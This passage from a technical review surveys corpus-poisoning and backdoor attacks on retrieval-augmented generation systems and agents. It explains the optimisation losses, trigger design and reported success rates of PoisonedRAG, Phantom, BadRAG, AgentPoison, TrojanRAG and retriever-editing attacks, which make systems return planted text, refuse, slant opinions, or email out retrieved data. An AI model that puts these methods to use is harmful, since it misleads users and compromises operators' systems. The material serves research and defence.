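The figures in the middle column are fairly consistent, with a single PoisonedRAG text succeeding about half to two thirds of the time. The newer attacks can't be ranked from the right-hand column because the studies used different generators and scoring. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) used GPT-4 to judge whether each answer endorsed the false claim. If it had instead searched the output for the false answer, as *One Shot Dominance* did, the figures in the bottom row would be 64% and 69%. Some outputs evidently mention the false answer without endorsing it.

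### Making planted text look ordinary

An attacker also has to get the text past anyone or anything that checks documents. One common check uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of n tokens w₁ to wₙ,

PPL = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

If the model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/30, the text's perplexity is 30. Natural prose has a lower perplexity than random strings. In Qian's tests, genuine Natural Questions passages averaged 28.4, while passages made with Zhong and colleagues' method averaged 847.2.

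SilentRetrieval starts from a genuine passage on the topic of the target question. A search procedure changes words to keep the passage similar to the question and penalises versions with high perplexity. A language model then adds a sentence with the false claim in the style of the passage. The finished texts had an average perplexity of 32.4. On Natural Questions, with a store of 361,000 passages, the retriever placed the planted text in the top 10 for 84.6% of questions, and 57.5% of the answers endorsed the false claim.

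Each question's genuine passage had originally ranked first. When Qian added only the false sentence, without the word changes, the passage reached the top 10 for only 38.2% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 14.7%. Even a relevant extra sentence can move a passage's vector away from the question's.

Ten people with experience in language research also rated 600 documents for suspiciousness. Their combined ratings flagged 14.7% of the SilentRetrieval texts, 56.7% of the PoisonedRAG texts and 7.3% of the genuine ones. The difference between SilentRetrieval and genuine text was not statistically significant, but a study with only 150 documents of each kind could easily miss a real difference. Papers also disagree about how natural PoisonedRAG texts look. Qian measured an average perplexity of 412.6 for them on Natural Questions, while *One Shot Dominance* reports 73.8 for the black-box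 version, using the same language model. The higher figure could come from an optimised S, since the black-box version uses the plain question, which is natural text.

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a reward, can also produce fluent poisoned documents. *VerTox* (2026) describes training small language models to write these documents, rewarding them both for outranking a target document and for corrupting its facts. It reports "near-perfect" ranking success against the main types of neural ranking model and a commercial embedding model. The planted documents also made a RAG application significantly less accurate, but a less accurate answer is not necessarily one the attacker chose.

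Unlike the single-text attacks, *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) divides the poison among several documents, each only mildly misleading. The attack depends on weak signals adding up in the generator's context, so it benefits when the system retrieves more texts. Raising k from 2 to 5 had the largest effect of any factor on how much poison the system retrieved. Poisoning two databases made the planted passages more competitive with clean ones, while more diverse clean sources reduced the risk. With PoisonedRAG, a larger k eventually helps the defender, because the attacker runs out of planted texts and genuine ones fill the remaining places. An operator who raises k to dilute a few strong texts may therefore let in more weak ones. However, the finding about k covers only how much poison the system retrieves, which does not by itself determine the generator's answer.

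### Refusals and shifted opinions

An attacker may prefer no answer to a false one. For instance, a company could want a system to stay silent about a product recall. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) introduces "blocker" documents, which make the system refuse to answer. With several language models, one blocker in the store was enough to prevent an answer to a particular question. A blocker meets the generation condition by prompting a refusal, so it doesn't need to make a false claim believable.

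One method of producing blocker documents only requires querying the target system and reading its replies, but these documents are easy to detect. It was still unknown whether a single document could block a whole class of questions. The study also argues that resistance to jamming is a safety property that existing tests do not measure. A cautious generator may be easier to jam because it already declines to answer in more situations.

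On controversial subjects, where there may be no single false answer to plant, other attackers try to make the system's answers favour one side. The attacker in *FlippedRAG* (2025) does this without access to the retriever. The attacker asks the system many questions, infers from its behaviour how it ranks documents, and builds a substitute retriever. The attacker then adapts text to the substitute, and this text changes the real system's rankings, which changes the opinions in its answers.

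*Topic-FlipRAG* (2025) extends this approach to many questions on one topic. A PoisonedRAG text is written for a question the attacker has chosen, but people ask different questions about a political issue. Topic-FlipRAG is also a black-box attack, and it was tested on a system that uses the earlier conversation to rewrite each question before searching. It outperformed the attacks it was compared with on every measure. Such an attack would be hard for users to notice, because an answer can be slanted even when every sentence in it is true.

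### Poisoning without training

None of these attacks changes a weight in the victim's retriever or generator. Some attackers train their own models, such as the writing models in VerTox, but the operator never installs them.

PoisonedRAG exploits the normal behavior of the system's components, so it does not depend on a flaw in any one model. Zou and colleagues tested the black-box version on eight generators and found success rates between 88% and 99%. With PaLM 2 and three retrievers, the rates ranged from 83% to 100%. Those generators are old by 2026 standards, but a newer generator's answer still depends on which retrieved text it follows.

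An attack that leaves the retriever's weights unchanged may still work only on that retriever. Zhong and colleagues made their passages for one retriever, and the passages succeeded on less than 0.5% of questions when tried on another, even a closely related one, so an operator could defeat them by changing the retriever. SilentRetrieval also optimises its text against one retriever, Contriever, but keeps the text fluent and on topic, so it is likely to match the question for any good retriever. Its planted documents reached the top 10 for an average of 64.7% of questions on five other retrievers.

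The harm can also be limited to the questions the attacker targets. Zou and colleagues tested 1,000 other questions on a store that contained their black-box texts. The retriever returned a planted text for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed.

The generator's knowledge from training offers some protection against planted documents. About 18% of SilentRetrieval's failures involved well-established constants such as the speed of light, where the model's own knowledge overrode the planted text. That knowledge helps little with the questions operators install retrieval to answer, such as what a firm's internal rules are or what this year's opening hours are.

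## Planted documents that act only when a trigger appears

Each PoisonedRAG text targets one question, while the passages of Zhong and colleagues match almost any question. A third kind of planted document matches every question that contains a chosen word, and no others. The system answers normally until someone uses that word. From the outside, it looks like a system with a backdoored model, although the retriever's and generator's weights are clean.

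### Matching the trigger and nothing else

Let t be the trigger and q ⊕ t a question with the trigger added. The planted text p now has two retrieval conditions:

- p is in R_k(q ⊕ t, D ∪ {p}), so the retriever returns it for questions with the trigger.
- p is not in R_k(q, D ∪ {p}), so the retriever leaves it out for questions without the trigger.

Chaudhari, Severi and colleagues (2024), in *Phantom*, combine the two into one quantity. They take n unrelated questions, make a copy of each with the trigger added, and search for a text that makes this loss as small as possible:

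L(p) = (1/n) Σᵢ [ s(qᵢ, p) − s(qᵢ ⊕ t, p) ]

The loss falls when p scores lower on the plain questions or higher on the triggered ones. If the score is a dot product, the best vector for p points in the direction that the trigger moves the questions' vectors on average.

Suppose the trigger on the town's website is "Riverside", the name of a district, and every vector has a third coordinate for how strongly a text concerns Riverside. The four genuine texts have 0 there. When a resident adds "in Riverside" to the library question, its vector changes from (0.8, 0.6, 0) to (0.48, 0.36, 0.8). The same addition changes the vector of a question about the swimming pool from (0.28, 0.96, 0) to (0.168, 0.576, 0.8). The attacker plants text E, whose vector is (0.28, 0, 0.96).

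| Text | Library question | Library question with "Riverside" | Pool question | Pool question with "Riverside" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (library, Saturdays) | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| B (library hours) | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| C (swimming pool) | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| D (council meetings) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| E (planted) | 0.22 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.82 |
| Top 2 | A, B | E, A | C, A | E, C |

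E averages 0.15 on the plain questions and 0.86 on the triggered ones, so its loss is −0.71, compared with 0.38 for text A. E ranks last or nearly last for both plain questions and first for both triggered ones, even though the questions are about different topics. In a real store, genuine texts about Riverside would compete with E. The loss does not include these texts, so a low value does not guarantee a place in the top k.

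The attacker also cannot use just any word as a trigger. Chaudhari and colleagues first tried a passage that only repeated the trigger word, and it never reached the top five, because the retriever compares overall meaning. They then ran the optimised attack with 198 words, and only about half met the low standard of more than one success. The words that worked tended to be the ones that moved the questions' vectors furthest. "Kindly", the trigger in the town's tampered encoder, would probably fail in a planted-document attack, since it hardly changes what a question is about.

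The generation condition also changes, because the attacker does not know what people will ask about Riverside, and a ready-made false answer such as "noon" would rarely fit. The attacks below instead plant instructions, slanted material or examples of bad behaviour.

### Phantom and names that people type anyway

Phantom's triggers are words that users type naturally, such as a brand or a celebrity's name. The attacker plants one document containing a command for the generator and a string optimised with the loss above, so the attack combines corpus poisoning with indirect prompt injection. If the generator would not follow the command, the attacker adds a second string optimised to make it do so.

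Chaudhari and colleagues first assume an attacker who has the weights of both the retriever and the generator. The attacker must also get one file into the user's collection, perhaps as an email attachment, but needs no knowledge of the other documents. The command can serve any of five goals:

- refusing to answer;
- expressing a hostile opinion of the person or brand named;
- insulting or threatening the user;
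- revealing the retrieved passages;
- misusing a tool, in this case by emailing those passages to the attacker.

In the main tests, the store held the MS MARCO collection of more than eight million passages, Contriever retrieved five passages per question, and the generators were open models with two to eight billion parameters. Each trigger was tested on 25 real questions that already contained it. Contriever failed to retrieve the planted passage for 0% to 10.7% of these questions, depending on the trigger.

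The hostile opinion appeared in 80% to 96% of answers under the attack and in none without it, but an answer counted as a success even if only its opening was hostile. Llama 3 8B, which had the highest rate, tended to say it hated the basketball player LeBron James or the Xbox and then answer the question helpfully.

The refusal rates of 67% to 100% need a different correction because some of these small models often refused even without the attack. With questions about Spotify as the trigger, the attack raised the refusal rate from 57.3% to 66.7% for Gemma-7B and from 18.6% to 81.3% for Llama 3 8B.

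The other goals were harder to reach. Llama 3 8B misused the email tool for 64% of questions, and getting insults and threats past safety training took much more optimisation. When the attacker could not use the generator's weights, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 51% to 68% of triggered questions and GPT-4 only 11% to 25%. All these generators date from before 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer models.

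The attack depends even more on the retriever. A passage made for Contriever reached the top five only 16% of the time on a version of Contriever further trained on MS MARCO. It never reached the top five on two other retrievers, including the one by Karpukhin and colleagues. Changing the documents mattered much less, as a passage made using MS MARCO reached the top five every time among the Natural Questions documents. The encoder determines how the trigger changes a question's vector, so this effect stays the same when the documents change.

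Chaudhari and colleagues also attacked NVIDIA's ChatRTX without knowing which retriever it used. They prepared the passages with Contriever and added a single file to each of two document collections. In a small collection of texts about gaming, the file ranked first for questions that mentioned the Xbox, and the program gave hostile answers. In a collection of about 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron, the trigger "credit" made the program print the retrieved emails in full. They reported the attack to NVIDIA.

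This shows the attack could work on a released product, but the paper gives a few example questions here rather than a success rate. Both stores were also far smaller than MS MARCO, which may have made it easier for a passage made for another retriever to reach the top.

There is less evidence about questions without the trigger. In the Enron test, a question about financial tips without the word "credit" did not retrieve the file. Chaudhari and colleagues do not report how often such questions retrieve a planted document overall, although avoiding retrieval for them is half of the attack's objective.

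### BadRAG and triggers grouped by topic

*BadRAG* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) does measure both halves. Its trigger is a topic rather than a word. To target the Republican Party, for example, the attacker collects terms common in writing about it, such as "Trump", "Red States" and "Pro-Life", any of which should activate the attack. The attacker knows the retriever's weights but not the generator's.

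For a single trigger, the attacker looks for a passage p that minimises the average over questions q of

−log ( exp s(q ⊕ t, p) / [ exp s(q ⊕ t, p) + Σᵢ exp s(qᵢ, p) ] )

This is the contrastive loss that trains retrievers, with the triggered question as the positive and plain questions qᵢ as the negatives. The BadRAG attacker lowers it by changing the words of p instead of the retriever's weights.

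A single passage cannot easily match dozens of terms whose vectors point in different directions. Xue and colleagues therefore make one passage per term, group the passages with similar vectors, and optimise one merged passage for each group. With ten merged passages, the retriever returned a planted passage for 98.2% of triggered questions. When they optimised passages for all the terms at once, the rate was 29.6% with ten passages and 71.5% with 200.

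The table gives the share of Natural Questions queries for which at least one planted passage reached the top results. ANCE is another dense retriever, trained on MS MARCO.

| Retriever | Top 1, no trigger | Top 1, trigger | Top 10, no trigger | Top 10, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.21% | 98.2% | 0.43% | 99.9% |
| Karpukhin and colleagues' | 0% | 13.9% | 0.11% | 16.9% |
| ANCE | 0.14% | 61.6% | 0.18% | 74.9% |

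The attack stays hidden with all three retrievers, but it is reliable only with Contriever, so the headline figures of 98.2% retrieval and ten passages apply to the most vulnerable of the three. Xue and colleagues report that the ten passages make up 0.04% of the corpus. That would make the corpus about 25,000 texts, roughly a hundredth the size of the Natural Questions corpus that Zou and colleagues used, and a planted text has fewer texts to outrank in a smaller corpus.

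One of the two ways BadRAG affects the generator is through passages that present the retrieved context as private, so that a model with safety training declines to use it. On triggered Natural Questions queries, GPT-4 refused 74.6% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 99.5%, compared with at most 0.03% on clean queries. A plain command to ignore the context produced refusals only 2.4% of the time. Xue and colleagues attribute Claude's higher rate to its stronger alignment. This fits the suspicion, raised by the work on blocker documents, that cautious models are easier to stop from answering.

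The other kind of passage contains genuine but one-sided articles. With these in the store, the share of negative answers from GPT-4 rose from 0.2% to 72% for questions about Donald Trump and from 3% to 79% for questions about TikTok. For questions with the trigger "Chinese", it rose from zero to only 30%. The quality scores of the answers barely fell. Passages written simply to be negative about Trump produced negative answers 4% of the time, far less often than the real articles did. The real articles also contain no false statement for a fact-checker to find. These generators are also no longer current.

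A defender may be able to detect the attack from the retrieval scores. In the town's store, removing "Riverside" from the library question lowers E's score from 0.90 to 0.22. Xue and colleagues propose masking words in a question and looking for such drops. Masking one word at a time worked for one-word triggers but often missed two-word triggers, because the remaining word kept the score high. Masking more words at once also lowers the scores of questions without a trigger, and a defender does not know how long the trigger is.

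### AgentPoison and a trigger made for the purpose

Phantom and BadRAG use words people already use as triggers and fit a document to them. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) instead optimises the trigger. It targets agents, systems in which a language model plans and takes actions, often by looking up records of how it handled similar tasks. The attacker adds records of harmful actions to the agent's memory or knowledge base. When the agent retrieves these records, it treats them as examples to follow.

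The attacker searches for a trigger that moves any instruction's vector far from those of ordinary instructions, and moves different instructions to nearly the same place. The attacker puts the planted records in that otherwise empty region, so they are by a wide margin the nearest records to a triggered instruction but far from an ordinary one. This avoids Phantom's problem of words that barely move a question, since the attacker picks the trigger for its effect on the vector. The trigger must also be coherent with the text around it, so that it does not look like a random string.

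Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can add some records and knows the encoder's weights, though they report that the triggers transfer well to other encoders. They tested a driving agent, a question-answering agent and EHRAgent, which works with health records. On each, the attack's average success rate was above 80% with less than 0.1% of the records poisoned, and performance on instructions without the trigger fell by less than 1%. Agents' abilities have changed a great deal since then, but the geometry of the embedding space depends on the encoder.

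Nobody will type an optimised trigger by accident, as they might a celebrity's name, so the attacker must either send the instruction or get the trigger into someone else's. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, treat attacks that alter the user's question as a separate category, closer to jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get past a model's safeguards.

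They also re-tested all three attacks under common conditions, measuring how often each made a RAG system refuse to answer. On Natural Questions, the success rate was 99% for AgentPoison, 35% for BadRAG and zero for Phantom. On expanded versions of the store, success was near zero. These results suggest that the original rates depended heavily on the setting, but the re-test did not measure how well the attacks slant opinions or misdirect agents.

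### Triggers in a shared prompt

Two attacks from 2025, AIP and PR-Attack, deliver the trigger by hiding it in the prompt that accompanies a question. Many people reuse instructions they find online or that a colleague wrote, and an operator may attach the same template to every question. The user then types an ordinary question and unknowingly activates the attack.

In AIP (adversarial instructional prompt), the wording of a shared instruction changes what the retriever returns. The attacker has to make the instruction natural and useful enough for people to adopt, and effective across different phrasings of a question. PR-Attack pairs a small number of planted texts with a trigger in the prompt. The texts match the target question with or without the trigger, which determines only whether the generator gives the attacker's answer.

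Unlike Phantom, both attacks require the attacker to control part of the prompt as well as add texts to the store. The attacker could get that control by publishing an instruction that others copy, tampering with a template or working for the company that supplies it. Someone with that much control could write a harmful command directly into the prompt, but splitting the attack makes each half look more innocent. An auditor who reads the instruction without the planted texts may see only a slightly odd phrase. However, the operator can stop the attack by catching either half, because neither has the intended effect without the other.

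### Whether to call this a backdoor

Most of the researchers who built these attacks call them backdoors. Xue and colleagues use the term "retrieval backdoor". Chaudhari and colleagues use "backdoor poisoning", though they add that Phantom "mimics" the effects of a conventional backdoor without any training, like the other "test-time backdoors" of Tran and colleagues. The argument for the term is that the system misbehaves when the trigger is present and passes every test that leaves it out.

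The argument against calling these attacks backdoors is that they don't train any model. The encoder embeds "Riverside" as it always did, and deleting the planted document ends the attack. Zhang, Xin and colleagues therefore class all three as poisoning attacks. The NeurIPS conference lists AgentPoison, by Chen and colleagues, under two titles, only one of which contains "backdoor".

Another difficulty with defining a backdoor by behaviour alone is that an honest leaflet about Riverside would also rank high for questions that mention Riverside and low for the rest, as a retriever is meant to rank it. Phantom's document differs from the leaflet because it is retrieved whatever else the question asks and carries a hidden command. BadRAG's one-sided articles are closer to the leaflet. A reader who found one in the store might see only a critical article about a politician, with some meaningless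 words attached to help the retriever find it.

"Backdoor" therefore fairly describes what a user experiences, but the term is little help in repairing the system unless it is also clear where the behaviour is stored. Even deleting the planted document may not be enough if an agent writes its own memories. A single hostile entry in those memories can influence behaviour over a long period, according to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a 2026 study of memory poisoning.

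Some attacks compromise both the corpus and the retriever. *Your RAG is Unfair* (Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) describes BiasRAG, which pairs planted documents with a compromised question encoder. If an operator deletes those documents, the encoder is still compromised, and the attacker can plant new documents for it to retrieve.

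## Retrievers trained or edited to carry a backdoor

The BadRAG attacker keeps the retriever fixed and rewrites a passage until the retriever returns it for triggered questions. An attacker who controls the retriever's training can instead change the weights and leave the passage as it is. The passage then need not resemble the question, because the training pairs determine which passages match which questions.

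### How training puts a trigger into the weights

The attacker adds poisoned pairs to the retriever's contrastive training data. Each pair matches a question containing the trigger with a text the attacker wants the system to return. As with any other pair, training moves the question's vector towards the text's vector. If the triggered questions cover many subjects, the trigger is the best predictor of the attacker's text, so the encoder learns to place new questions containing the trigger near that text too.

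Poisoned pairs alone could also drag ordinary questions towards the chosen text, and the operator would soon notice. The attacker therefore trains on clean and poisoned pairs together. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) write the combined loss in *Backdoor in the Loop* essentially as

L(θ) = L_clean(θ) + λ · L_attack(θ)

Here θ stands for the retriever's weights. L_clean is the usual contrastive loss for ordinary questions and their correct texts, and it keeps those questions near the same texts as before. L_attack is low when triggered questions score highest with the attacker's texts. λ sets how much L_attack counts. A larger λ favours a reliable backdoor but risks worse results on ordinary questions.

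The example of the town's four texts shows why both terms are needed. Suppose one clean pair matches the library question with text A, which gives the Saturday closing time, and one poisoned pair matches the same question plus "kindly" with text D, which is about council meetings. For each pair, the other three texts are the negatives, and λ is 1. The table compares three encoders. "Moves to D" means the encoder outputs (−0.6, 0.8), which is D's vector.

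| Encoder | Clean loss | Attack loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores "kindly" | 1.076 | 2.036 | 3.112 |
| Moves every question to D | 1.639 | 0.919 | 2.558 |
| Moves only questions with "kindly" to D | 1.076 | 0.919 | 1.995 |

The second and third encoders have the same attack loss, so training on that loss alone would not favour either. Adding the clean loss makes training favour the encoder that passes the operator's tests. In a real network, both losses affect the same weights, so retrieval for ordinary questions usually still gets somewhat worse.

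### Grammatical errors as triggers

An attacker can backdoor a retriever by contaminating its training data, without running the training. *Whispers in Grammars* (Long, Deng and colleagues, 2024) assumes the attacker never sees the weights or the training settings. The triggers are grammatical errors, such as a wrong verb form or a missing article, modelled on 27 types of error in a collection of student essays.

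Long and colleagues put errors into both the question and its correct passage in 20% of the training pairs. Every question keeps its correct passage, so checking the pairs for false matches finds none, but the retriever learns to match questions with errors to passages with errors. The attacker then needs passages with errors in the store. The researchers used 10,000, or 0.048% of the 21 million Wikipedia passages in their store.

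They counted a success whenever at least one of these passages reached the top results, so their rates do not show how often a generator would give a false answer. Across five sets of questions, a planted passage reached the top five for 8.8% to 52.2% of questions with errors and for at most 1.5% of questions without errors. A planted passage reached the top 50 for 31.1% to 74.0% of questions with errors. On error-free Natural Questions queries, the backdoored retriever found a correct passage in its top five 67.4% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a clean one.

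The figure of 0.048% understates the effort the attack requires, since the attacker also has to alter a fifth of the training pairs. How well the attack works depends on which negatives the victim uses in training, which the attacker does not choose. Long and colleagues compared different negatives on WebQuestions, another set of questions. The table gives the share of questions for which a planted passage reached the top five. The "hard" negatives are near misses found with BM25.

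| Negatives for each question | Questions with errors | Questions without errors |
|---|---|---|
| 127 from the same batch | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| 127 from the batch and 128 hard | 12.5% | 0.3% |
| 63 from the batch and 64 hard | 10.3% | 0.3% |
| The same, leaving poisoned passages out of the negatives | 50.1% | 7.2% |
| 128 hard | 59.9% | 14.5% |

Hard negatives normally improve a retriever, but here they strengthen the backdoor. Batch negatives work against it because a batch contains other poisoned pairs, so the loss pushes a question with errors away from other passages with errors. Hard negatives come mostly from clean text and don't have this effect. In the fourth row, removing the poisoned passages from the negatives raised the rate from 10.3% to 50.1%, which supports this explanation. However, training on hard negatives alone also made planted passages appear for 14.5% of error-free questions,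 which an operator would probably notice.

Some grammatical errors work much better as triggers than others. When a single type of error was the trigger, planted passages reached the top five results for 20.4% of questions with wrong verb forms but only 2.2% of those with wrong prepositions. People make such mistakes on their own, and those writing in a second language would probably set off the backdoor most often.

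### Topics, stock phrases and social groups as triggers

In *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Clop and Teglia (2024) use the same kind of weakness to deliver instructions. Their attacker compromises the fine-tuning of a dense retriever so that it returns one fixed document, which contains a prompt injection, for questions about a chosen topic. The attacker aims to do more than spread misinformation, since a generator that follows the injected prompt could carry out any instruction in it.

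An ordinary retriever would give a low rank to a planted document containing a command to the generator, because the command has little in common with a question about, say, opening hours. Phantom's attacker gets around this with an optimised string of words, which a reader may find suspicious. A backdoored retriever can retrieve the document without such a string, but the attacker needs access to both the fine-tuning process and the document store.

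The attacker in *TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) trains the retriever, adds texts to the store and publishes the result for others to download. Cheng and colleagues plant several backdoors at once, with a separate attack term in the loss for each trigger. Some triggers are meaningless pairs of letters that only the attacker would type. Others are common phrases such as "Can you tell me", so an ordinary user sets off the attack without knowing it.

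A language model writes the planted texts to support the attacker's answer. To make the backdoors easier to learn, Cheng and colleagues group questions by type and give each group one target. For example, every triggered "who" question leads to the same name. They also extract people, places and relations from the questions and add them to the training texts, which improved retrieval for both clean and triggered questions.

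When questions from Natural Questions carried the attacker's own triggers, four language models of about seven billion parameters gave exactly the target answer 76.5% to 90% of the time. In a clean system, three of them gave it for at most 5% of questions. The fourth, ChatGLM, gave it 57% of the time even in a clean system, so the backdoor explains only part of its 83.5% under attack. On questions without a trigger, the share of correct answers fell by 1 to 4 percentage points.

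BiasRAG, the attack by Bagwe and colleagues on both the question encoder and the store, has a less specific target than a name or a document. According to Tran and colleagues, the attacker poisons the encoder during pre-training so that it places questions containing the trigger close to both a demographic group and concepts associated with bias against it. An operator who later fine-tunes the encoder starts from weights that already contain this association.

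An attacker can also bias answers without a backdoored retriever. Tran and colleagues also describe BRRA, which plants plausible biased documents in the store, then adds more documents made from the system's own biased answers. BRRA needs repeated access to the store, while BiasRAG needs early access to the encoder, so a defence against one may miss the other.

### Editing a finished retriever

Companies that release a retriever often keep its training data private, which makes the data hard to poison. Two recent attacks avoid this problem by changing the weights of a finished model. In both, the attacker chooses particular questions in advance, and each question acts as its own trigger.

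Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*, call their method CAREAttack. For each target question, the attacker has a set of malicious passages and a set of genuine ones that compete with them. The attacker records the numbers that the question produces just before a chosen matrix in the network, as a vector k. A second vector, r, describes how the matrix's output should change to bring the question closer to the malicious passages and further from the genuine ones. The edit ΔW should then satisfy

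ΔW k ≈ r

for all the target questions at once, while staying small. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so the attacker does not have to retrain the network step by step.

If two questions produce similar vectors k but need opposite changes, one edit would partly cancel the other. Liu and colleagues put such questions into separate groups, compute an edit for each group, and remove the conflicting parts before adding the edits together. They then adjust the edited weights so that other questions produce nearly the same rankings as before. This adjustment requires only the original retriever's results on some other questions, not its training data.

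The attack changed 1.58% of the weights in Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a public retriever. Liu and colleagues tested 100 target questions from each of three datasets, with five malicious passages per question in the store. On Natural Questions, the average number of these passages in the top five rose from 2.65 to 4.93. For questions outside the target list, the average number of correct passages in the top five changed by 0.0024, compared with 0.0747 before the repair.

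The edit's effect on answers depended on how well the malicious passages already matched the questions. The table shows how often the generator gave the attacker's answer, first with the original retriever and then with the edited one. The malicious passages were in the store both times.

| Questions | LLaMA-7B, original → edited | Mistral-7B, original → edited |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 76% → 81% | 94% → 96% |
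| Natural Questions | 62% → 86% | 73% → 98% |
| MS MARCO | 29% → 78% | 47% → 93% |

On HotpotQA, the planted passages produced nearly all of the attack's effect without any edit to the retriever. Editing the retriever made the largest difference on MS MARCO, where few of the planted passages had ranked highly before the edit. Both generators date from 2023, so the absolute rates may not apply to newer ones, but the improvement in retrieval does not depend on the generator's age.

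Further training by the operator did not undo the edit. After fine-tuning on harmless pairs that excluded the target questions, the retriever kept 81.5% to 94.3% of the gain in malicious passages. Editing for 300 questions took little computing power, about 44 minutes on one GPU.

In *DisarmRAG*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) edit a retriever to counter a common defense against poisoning. Operators often instruct the generator to check the retrieved texts or draw on its own knowledge, and Dai and colleagues found that such instructions cut the average success rate of earlier poisoning attacks from 82.3% to 22.3%. Their attacker therefore plants false passages and instructions that discourage the generator from checking, then edits the retriever to return both for the target questions.

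A second network, trained beforehand, turns one example of the desired behaviour into an edit of the form

ΔW = U Vᵀ

U and V are matrices with few columns, so their product can alter the retriever's behaviour in only a few directions. Training the second network on both examples that should change and examples that should not helps confine the effect to the target questions. Dai and colleagues searched for planted instructions that work under different operators' prompts by simulating a contest in which one side strengthened the operator's prompt and the other revised the planted text.

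The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across six language models, including 94.75% with the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. With GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, it succeeded 94% of the time, 46 percentage points above PoisonedRAG. On BEIR, a standard collection of retrieval tests, the edited retriever's results differed from the original's by less than 1%.

These tests used general-knowledge questions. For questions about a firm's internal rules, which the generator did not learn in training, the attacker might not need to disable the checking.

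### A backdoored retriever over an unchanged store

All the attacks above, as tested, put malicious texts in the store. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao) instead studies a malicious provider who supplies a retriever checkpoint (a file of trained weights), which the victim uses to index a clean collection. The attacker cannot add, edit or delete documents, and the rest of the system stays as the victim built it.

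In the setting of Xu, Hua and Xiao, the victim's system is an agent that reads the user's question, writes a search query, reads the results, and then either writes another query or answers. In each round, the retriever receives the user's question together with the agent's latest query. A trigger in the question therefore reaches the retriever every time, but the backdoor has to work alongside changing queries that the attacker cannot predict. A wrong result in one round can also affect what the agent searches for next.

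The attacker may have one of three goals:

- **Hiding evidence.** The retriever returns passages with little relevance in place of those that support the answer, so the agent answers wrongly or gives up.
- **Repeating one document.** The retriever keeps returning a document that the attacker has chosen from those already in the store.
- **Prolonging the search.** The retriever returns passages that lead the agent to keep searching, which costs the operator time and money.

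For the first goal, the attacker takes the passages that the original retriever scored lowest for a question and trains the backdoored one to rank them highest when the trigger appears. Xu, Hua and Xiao trained on 27,500 clean examples and 2,752 poisoned ones, and tried three triggers: "author", "how" and a pair of hash signs. They attacked the retrievers E5 and Contriever, and tested each on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from TriviaQA. The agent was based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and searched Wikipedia.

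They scored answers by F1, which is 100 when an answer has exactly the same words as the correct one and lower when words are missing or extra. With the backdoored retriever, adding the trigger to questions lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points. On clean questions, its F1 differed from the original retriever's by at most 1.92 points, and that largest difference was an improvement. An operator comparing the two retrievers on ordinary questions could therefore prefer the backdoored one.

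The losses were larger on HotpotQA, where the agent must combine facts from several documents. On TriviaQA, F1 stayed between about 47 and 52 even with the trigger, perhaps because the language model could answer many of the questions without the retrieved documents.

The trigger can also appear in ordinary questions. Xu, Hua and Xiao tested 90 unaltered questions containing the word "author" and found that F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower with the backdoored retrievers than with the original ones. Such a common trigger affects more users, but it also gives the operator more chances to notice the problem.

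For the second goal, they chose the existing article on Pavia Cathedral. With the trigger, the retriever returned it in every round for at least 99.8% of questions, whatever the agent searched for. Without the trigger, the article appeared for 1.8% to 2.7% of questions, compared with none for the original retriever. The trigger lowered F1 by 22.5 to 30.1 points and added about one round to the average search. This version did slightly more damage to ordinary questions, lowering F1 by up to 2.4 points.

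Promoting an article about a cathedral tests how reliably the retriever can return one chosen document, but a real attacker could pick something more useful, such as an outdated notice. If the town's document store still held last year's opening hours, a backdoored retriever could keep returning them without anyone adding text P. But the attacker cannot make the retriever return a false statement that no document contains.

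For the third goal, Xu, Hua and Xiao first trained a separate model to judge which passages tend to come just before an agent stops searching. They used its scores to choose passages associated with further searching, then trained the retriever to return them for triggered questions. At the strongest setting, the average number of rounds rose by 78% to 88%, the amount of text in the agent's final context by 81% to 87%, and the time to answer by 80% to 126%. The answers also got worse, with F1 falling by 24 to 29 points. Every run still stopped by itself before the limit of 100 rounds.

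Xu, Hua and Xiao also found that further processing of a backdoored retriever can make it look cleaner to detectors while the backdoor keeps working.

The attacker in these experiments needs some knowledge of the document store, because the training uses candidate documents from it. That is a reasonable assumption for Wikipedia, published papers or public technical manuals, which anyone can copy. It is much less reasonable for a company's private files, and the experiments do not show how well a backdoor trained on public documents would work on them. A stronger agent might also recognise irrelevant results and answer from its own knowledge.

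### What the attacker has to control

The seven attacks require different kinds of access. "Store" in the table refers to texts that the attacker adds.

| Attack | Access to the retriever | Store | What activates the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Part of the training data | Passages with errors | Grammatical errors |
| Clop and Teglia | Fine-tuning | A document with instructions | A topic |
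| TrojanRAG | Training of the published retriever | False texts | Letter pairs or stock phrases |
| BiasRAG | Pre-training of the question encoder | Biased texts | Triggered questions about a group |
| CAREAttack | Weights of a finished retriever | Malicious passages, or existing ones if suitable | Listed questions |
| DisarmRAG | Weights of a finished retriever | Instructions and false passages | Listed questions |
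| *Backdoor in the Loop* | Training of the supplied checkpoint | Nothing | A word or symbol |

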